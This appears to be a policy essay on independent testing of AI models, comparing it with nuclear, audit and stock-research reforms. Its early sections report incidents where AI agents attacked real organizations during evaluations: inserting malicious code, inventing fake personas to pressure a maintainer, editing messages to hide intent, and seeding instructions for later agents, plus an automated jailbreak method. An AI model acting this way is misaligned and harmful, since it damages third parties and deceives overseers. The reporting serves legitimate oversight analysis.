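AISI builds the simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where it tests models' hacking ability. Companies let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. In February 2026 it published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-protected models. The method can help developers find holes in their safeguards and attackers exploit them, so AISI faces the same disclosure decision as someone who finds a flaw in a router.

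The problem grows as the tests get harder. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, says a client wanted a version of a popular benchmark in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, he would have to buy zero-days for $50,000 to $100,000 each and outbid the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty zero-days would cost $2 million to $4 million, or 20 to 40% of CAISI's yearly budget.

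The evaluator would then have 40 working ways to break into other people's computers. If it told the software makers, they would patch the flaws, and models might learn the answers from the published fixes. If it kept quiet to preserve the test, it would be stockpiling zero-days, much as spy agencies do.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

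Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also left instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and the ratio of nine runs to one may exaggerate the difference between the models.

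No agent escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them the internet access a human attacker would have. The institute had accepted that risk with weaker models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Some tasks were also set up incorrectly, so the agents believed they could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI's agents had also been working on impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face.

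AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm from them. It published its account in August and planned an independent review by METR. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, with help from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. AISI may have found it easier to be frank because it has no product to protect. But its independence from sales did not make its tests safer, since it had made some of the same mistakes as the companies.

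### Meta's accident at Irregular

In the same weeks, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had attacked real organizations during tests at Irregular. The firm had mistakenly left its test machines connected to the internet. It had also given the models an invented target whose name matched a real website's address, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

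Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company and changed its internal systems. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a model uploaded a malicious program to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it.

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", in a statement that Willison quoted. This is accurate as far as anyone knows, but Meta chose the firm and supplied the model. Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Meta who approved the reduced safeguards and whether anyone watched the tests as they ran. She also called for federal standards for testing and containment.

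Irregular said that no model had escaped a sandbox and that it was writing a guide to safer testing. It has since cut off internet access entirely. It would not say whether other clients had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A commercial tester owes its clients confidentiality, so the public learned of these incidents when the clients chose to disclose them. Because three developers shared a supplier, one mistake affected them all. AISI has published research on hacking tests with Irregular, so government and commercial testers are not entirely separate.

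### How far outsiders are independent

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to AI companies judging their own risks. In remarks published by The Intercept and reproduced by the AI Now Institute, she criticized contracts under which the companies would forecast the dangers of future models for the Defense Department. She called this a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", and wanted independent assessment instead.

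Her criticism is strong when a company's forecast determines a decision, such as whether the department restricts that company's products. It is weaker when the department only wants to know what is coming, since the developers know more about their next models than anyone else. Independent assessment is also hard to arrange while developers control access to their models.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access to their models voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side." Some testers said they now had days with a model instead of weeks, and often had to share one connection with limits on its use. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report can't tell whether its next short deadline is a punishment or the result of a rushed launch.

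Companies can also choose among testers. Suppose each of three competent firms has an independent 20% chance of missing a real danger. A company that must rely on one firm picked at random has a 20% chance of getting a report that misses the danger. If it can ask all three and publish only the most favorable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, even if every firm is honest. A rule that companies must disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of this advantage.

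Even a fully independent tester needs a test that can distinguish between models. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking", because scores of 95% everywhere may mean that developers are training on the questions. If two models solve 95 and 98 of 100 challenges, they may be equally good, or the second may be far better at attacks too hard to be in the test. AISI has also found cheating in all its own hacking evaluations.

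An evaluator's budget also affects the result. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, an evaluator who can afford five attempts has only a 23% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who can afford 100 has a 99% chance. AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate the danger for this reason (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A developer that wants a reassuring report can get one by giving the evaluator only a few days and a small budget.

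### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers can test their models much more thoroughly than anyone else. They can examine a model throughout training, retrain it to remove its refusals and run it on their own computers for as long as they like. They also know which prompts and tools work best with it. An outsider who gets access a week before launch will probably find fewer of the model's capabilities. A poor test by an independent body may also reassure people more than it should.

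Every tester is also another place from which an unguarded model could do damage or leak. The accidents at Irregular and AISI support this argument, though OpenAI's accident happened in its own tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, added that a dangerous model may do harm during training or internal tests, before most outsiders see it. He concluded that outsiders should test earlier, which would require developers to give them more access.

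The argument about skill has weakened. AISI has hired good engineers despite paying less than companies do, and security experts widely cited its findings on Mythos Preview, as The Star noted. Developers also miss things. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of behavior as bad as that of Mythos 5 in the summer's incidents. As for the argument about access, developers choose how much access to give, and they could give outsiders the same tools and a month to use them.

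Even if an outside evaluator measured a model perfectly, its developer would still decide whether the result crossed the threshold for danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI companies, compared its members' danger thresholds for hacking. Amazon's threshold is about help for a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical. The forum concedes that words such as "significant" leave developers to judge how much help is too much.

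### What the law requires

Governments have taken different approaches to whether outsiders must test a model and whether anyone can stop its release.

| Rule | Must outsiders test? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for the riskiest models of companies that signed the code, with exceptions | It can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |
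| California's SB 53 | No, but developers must describe any outside testing | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No, testing before release is voluntary | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress | Yes, through the Energy Department | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part |

The European code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and find none. Because the field has so few experts, the second exception could apply so often that the requirement has little effect. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to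 examine models itself, appoint outside experts to do so and fine companies that don't cooperate.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's. The version the legislature passed would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. Both laws place duties on developers, so they set no containment standards for a firm like Irregular.

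Trump's order says explicitly that it creates no mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require the largest developers to submit their models to the Energy Department and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. But the ban applies only to developers that don't take part, so one that cooperated and got an alarming result could still release its model.

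Members of Congress disagree over whether the government should license evaluators. The accidents of July and August are the best argument for licensing. A license could require sealed test environments, live monitoring and prompt reports of accidents, and the government could withdraw it from a careless firm. Licensing would also stop a company from hiring an unqualified evaluator who would go easy on it. Opponents can reply that the field is small, that well-funded firms such as Irregular would qualify more easily than a nonprofit, and that an official could refuse a license to an evaluator whose findings were unwelcome. The last concern has some basis, since CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing.

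A license is also better evidence of a tester's competence than of its independence. A firm that depends on OpenAI for its next contract has the same reason to please OpenAI whether or not it is licensed. To change that, lawmakers would have to take the choice of tester away from the developer or have testers paid from a common fund.

The other dispute is over who should have the power to block a release. An agency could act within days and would have its own experts. But the American government is also a customer for these models, and the NSA may prefer to have them before others do. A court has no such conflict of interest, but it would need time and expert witnesses, and it would struggle to give a developer a fair chance to contest a classified benchmark.

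The result may depend most on who has the burden of proof. Tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, as the laboratory trial in biology was. After an inconclusive test, a company can release its model if the government must prove that it is dangerous, but has to wait if the company must prove that it is safe. In June, the administration halted Anthropic's newest models without either kind of proof.

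## How finance and nuclear power separated conflicting roles

Finance and nuclear power offer better evidence of what separating roles achieves than spy agencies or AI companies, where outsiders can rarely measure the effects. In 1974 Congress split the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 2002 and 2003 Congress and regulators restricted auditors who sold consulting to the companies they audited, and stock analysts who worked beside investment bankers. In each case, someone had to give an honest judgment while their employer gained from a favorable one. People who test AI models for danger face the same conflict, although none of these earlier cases involved attack and defense.

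### A commission that promoted and policed nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was already making the country's nuclear weapons when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The act required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements" that would slow the industry's growth.

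The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit, and the AEC's own panel of safety advisers doubted that the design was safe enough. The commissioners granted the construction permit anyway and kept the panel's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the commission to publish such reports. The reactor's core partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

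In 1961 the commission separated the roles internally by giving the regulatory staff a director who reported directly to the five commissioners instead of to the manager in charge of development. But the commissioners still oversaw both sides, and the regulators had no research money of their own. The division that developed reactors paid for safety experiments, and its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it uses.

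That dependence mattered when small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. The regulators had to write rules for large plants with few experiments to guide them. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules.

Critics of the AEC wanted to split it to improve safety, but others had different reasons. After the oil embargo of October 1973, President Nixon wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and the industry wanted faster licensing. The opening lines of the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) give "more efficient management" as its purpose. President Ford signed it on October 11, 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the breakup. Research, development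 and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

### The regulator after the split

Unlike its predecessor, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. The law gave it a research office, so it could order experiments without asking reactor developers. It could also be strict, as in March 1979, when it shut down five reactors after discovering an error in the calculations of how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

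But the NRC had also inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, along with their rules and habits. Two weeks after the shutdowns, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made the same mistake without serious damage. An NRC inspector had pressed his superiors about it, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived at the NRC.

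The NRC then posted full-time inspectors at every plant, required better operator training and set up an office to study smaller incidents. The accident therefore changed the regulator's work more visibly than the split had.

Critics have accused the NRC of capture, meaning that it serves the industry it regulates. In 1987 a House subcommittee titled its report on the agency *NRC Coziness with Industry*. The best evidence came from Davis-Besse, which NRC staff wanted shut by December 31, 2001, for an inspection of the reactor's lid. The agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

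The nuclear industry can influence the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) even though the agency has no legal duty to promote nuclear power. The NRC gets much of its information from plant owners and recruits from the same small pool of engineers as they do. Since 1990 the owners have also paid most of its budget through fees, but Congress decides the amount, so a company can't punish a strict inspector by paying less.

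Others think the NRC is too strict. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, although slower growth in demand and high interest rates explain much of that. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. These changes partly restored the regulator's role in promoting nuclear power, although the agencies remain separate.

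No one knows whether splitting the AEC made American reactors safer. No American commercial plant has had another accident as bad as Three Mile Island, but plant owners set up their own inspection body in 1979, which may be part of the reason. The split's clearest benefit was that it gave the regulator its own research budget. NIST was legally independent of the NSA but had no equivalent when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG.

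### Enron's auditor

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts off its books, and it went bankrupt in December 2001.

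As a safeguard, Andersen had a group of technical experts advise its auditors on difficult questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. The partners who dealt with Enron could overrule the group, and their success depended on keeping the client. Early in 2001 Enron complained about Bass, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

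The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002, bans auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. Auditors may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The committee is made up of directors with no other financial ties to the company, and it now hires, pays and oversees the auditor instead of the managers. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years.

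### Whether audits improved

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it. One is the going-concern warning, in which an auditor states substantial doubt that a client will survive the next year. Managers dislike these warnings, so an auditor who gives one to a failing company is probably not trying to please them. Another sign is the restatement, in which a company admits its earlier accounts were wrong.

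The evidence that consulting had spoiled audits was weaker than the Enron case suggests. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give failing clients a going-concern warning. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied companies that had restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000. They found no consistent link between restatements and the fees auditors received for designing computer systems or running internal audits, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors restated less often, perhaps because the auditors learned more about the company from the tax work. But these findings are averages over many clients, and they could hide a few very large ones for whom an audit firm would bend its judgment.

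Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that, after the law, managers relied less on accounting estimates to raise reported profits. Some turned instead to business decisions, such as cutting research or offering year-end discounts, which an auditor has no reason to question. The law came at about the same time as a market crash, prosecutions and several other reforms, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the consulting ban.

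The evidence on inspection is better, because some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors in, which gave researchers a comparison group. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies on American stock exchanges whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors couldn't. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. All of these companies were subject to American securities law, so the difference suggests that auditors report more problems when an inspector might read their files.

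### Walls inside the investment banks

Stock analysts had also failed to warn investors about Enron. On November 8, 2001, when the company admitted that it had overstated its profits for years, 10 of the 15 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares. Many worked for investment banks, which earn fees by helping companies sell shares and buy other companies. If a bank's analyst tells investors to sell a company's stock, the bank may lose that company as a client.

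GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that investigators said bankers had affected analysts' pay by evaluating them, influenced which companies they covered, and implicitly promised clients favorable research. Ten firms settled in April 2003, without admitting or denying the charges, and two more did so in 2004. The SEC, which regulates securities markets, announced that the ten would pay about $1.4 billion: $875 million in penalties and returned profits, $432.5 million for independent research, and $80 million for investor education.

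The settlement barred banks from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, directly or indirectly, and barred bankers from evaluating analysts or choosing which companies they covered. Research and banking departments needed separate offices, budgets, legal staff and chains of command. Analysts could not help win banking business, and banks had to set up firewalls to block improper communication between the two departments. Each bank also had to hire an independent monitor to check compliance and report to the regulators. Less strict rules had begun to take effect across the industry in July 2002.

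The pay rule left one link between analysts' pay and banking fees, because analysts could still share in the bank's overall profit. People who spoke to GAO considered this an inherent conflict, and a consumer group said that only a ban on doing both jobs would end it. How much the link matters depends on the size of the analyst's share. Suppose an analyst's honest sell rating costs her bank a $20 million fee. If she used to get 1% of such fees, she would have lost $200,000. If her bonus is now one hundred-thousandth of the bank's profit, she loses at most $200. The head of research has more reason to worry about the lost fee, because the department's whole budget depends on the bank's profit.

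### Fewer biased ratings

Analysts became less optimistic. A study by Brad Barber and colleagues, which GAO reviewed, found that the ratio of buy to sell recommendations peaked at 35 to 1 and had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003. But the decline began in mid-2000, two years before the new rules, when internet stocks were collapsing and analysts had less reason for optimism.

A better test compares analysts whose bank had sold a company's shares with other analysts who rated the same company at the same time. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) did this for ratings between November 2000 and December 2004. Before the rules, analysts with banking ties were more likely to recommend buying. Afterwards, both groups were optimistic equally often, though analysts with ties remained reluctant to give negative ratings.

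Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, measured the earlier bias and found that a recent share sale through the analyst's bank raised the odds of an optimistic rating by 50%. If an analyst without that tie had a 60% chance of recommending the stock, or odds of 1.5 to 1, the tied analyst had odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. Investors discounted part of this modest bias but not all of it, so those who took the ratings at face value paid too much.

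Some of the change was only relabelling. Banks had often rated a stock "hold" when they meant "sell", and Madureira found that the ten largest firms switched to "sell" after the rules. He also found them twice as likely as other firms to give a stock a negative rating. Since every firm had to follow the industry rules, this difference probably came from the settlement, with its fines, publicity and threat of harsher penalties.

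Congress later weakened one of the walls with the JOBS Act of 2012, which let analysts take a larger part when smaller companies first sold shares to the public. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) found that the research then became more biased. The companies, analysts and banks appeared to benefit, while investors lost out when the companies next reported their earnings. The bias fell when the walls went up and rose when one was weakened, which is stronger evidence that the walls worked than either change alone.

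### Lost information

Researchers judge how informative a stock recommendation is by how much the stock's price moves when the recommendation comes out. Kadan and colleagues found that buy ratings became rarer and moved prices more, while hold and sell ratings became more common and moved prices less. On average, recommendations became less informative. This is partly because a sell rating surprises investors less when a quarter of ratings are negative than when almost none are.

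Banks also simplified their rating scales. According to research by the economist Stulz, 85% of recommendations used a five-step scale before the settlement and less than 20% did afterwards, mostly because banks had moved to three steps. An investor could no longer tell a "strong buy" from an ordinary one. GAO found the research divided on the reforms' overall effect. Of four studies, three found that ratings became less informative or stayed the same, and one found that they became more informative.

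After the reforms, the best analysts left the profession at a higher rate. Li, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Regulations and brain drain*, followed the analysts whom professional investors voted the best in their fields. Among those at investment banks, 5.1% left the profession each year from 1995 to 2001, before the reforms, and 11.8% did from 2004 to 2007.

Li and colleagues used firms that did little or no investment banking as a comparison, and the rate there barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.4%. That group was small and had no stars in its first three years, so its figures are less stable. Pay is the most likely cause of the difference. At one large bank, the median analyst's bonus fell from $940,007 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. The end of the boom explains some of that drop, but Li and colleagues controlled for banking revenue, and stars in industries with the most banking business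 were the most likely to leave.

The analysts who left had moved prices more than those who stayed and covered the same companies. About 31% of those who left went to hedge funds and other investors, up from 24%. Their knowledge now served their new employers' clients instead of anyone who read a bank's research. A rule meant to protect small investors therefore deprived them of some good advice.

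Bankers had been paying for research that investors would not fund themselves. In a statement published by Markets Media, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda blames the settlement for a fall in research on small and medium-sized companies. Other factors also contributed, including a long decline in trading commissions.

### How the walls held up

Regulators kept checking firms, and their findings show how the walls failed. GAO reports that from 2005 to 2010 FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, carried out 791 examinations that covered the analyst rules and found deficiencies in 309 of them (39%), mostly in paperwork and disclosure. In 36 examinations of firms in the settlement, it found three breaches of the structural rules. At one firm, the system that blocked electronic messages between analysts and bankers did not work for nearly nine months. At another, the oversight committee had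 not reviewed research reports before publication as it should have.

Between 2005 and 2010, FINRA cut its examinations from 221 to 65, and the number that found deficiencies fell from 79 to 23. The share with deficiencies stayed at about 35%, so the number fell because FINRA examined firms less often, not because firms had become better at following the rules. GAO nonetheless treated the fall as part of a broadly reassuring record.

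Physical separation was the easiest rule to check but probably also the easiest to get around, since analysts and bankers could still meet outside the office. Two of the independent monitors conceded this but thought separate offices reminded staff that they weren't supposed to talk. Rules on pay discourage such meetings more effectively, because an analyst gains little from talking privately to a banker who can't affect her bonus.

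Bias also appeared in new forms. Analysts began to name "top picks", their best ideas among the stocks they already recommended. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* reports that top picks were more likely than other buy recommendations to be stocks of banking clients. They were also better investments on average, but some were poor choices that served the bank. Individual investors, unlike professionals, could not tell these from the good ones.

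The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) reports that the agency agreed in December 2025 to end what remained of the settlement, and that the court approved. Later industry rules had already replaced most of its terms. Cook, the head of FINRA, which wrote those rules, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. The rules cover more than 250 firms outside the settlement and still keep bankers away from analysts' pay and draft reports. Unlike the settlement, they don't require a chaperone for every conversation between the research and banking departments. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned that Wall Street might corrupt its analysts again.

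Cook answered that even the firms in the settlement had broken the rules. Several of them, along with a firm outside the settlement, had let analysts help pitch for the same share offering. He is right that the settlement did not prevent this, but FINRA's own rules didn't either. FINRA planned further changes to "streamline" its research rules from late 2026.

### Where the comparison breaks down

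Stock analysts are unusually easy to check. They publish thousands of ratings, and anyone can soon see how each stock performed, so Kadan and colleagues could detect a bias that no single rating would have revealed. A spy agency's decision to keep a software flaw, by contrast, is secret. An AI company tests a handful of major models a year, and if it withholds one because of a high danger score, nobody learns whether the score was right.

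Separation also does more harm when the two sides need the same knowledge. A bank's analyst can judge a company from its accounts without talking to the bank's dealmakers. The NSA's defenders lose warnings about foreign hackers if they are cut off from the agency's spies, which is one reason the agency has merged and separated the two so often. An AI company can separate the people who measure a model's hacking ability from the people who sell the model, but both groups still work with the same model.

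Pay rules would be harder to copy at an AI company than they look. A company could easily stop basing testers' bonuses on product launches, but staff at these companies often own shares, so a tester could lose far more than the analyst's trivial $200. If a delayed release cuts the company's value by 5%, a tester with $2 million in shares loses $100,000. The settlement dealt with conflicts of that size by ending the link between analysts' pay and banking fees, but changing a tester's bonus would not remove the conflict created by her shares. Forbidding testers to own shares could drive out the best of them, as lower bonuses probably drove out the star analysts.

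The banks also faced inspectors with the legal power to read their messages and fine them. An AI company's outside evaluators mostly see what the company agrees to show them. The NSA has overseers with access to its secrets, but they can publish little, so companies that distrust the agency can't check whether a wall inside it has held.

The regulators who policed the banks had no interest of their own in biased ratings. But the American government wants powerful AI models for its own intelligence agencies and military, much as the Atomic Energy Commission wanted reactors and bombs. A law that only separated testers from salespeople inside AI companies would not remove the government's conflict of interest.
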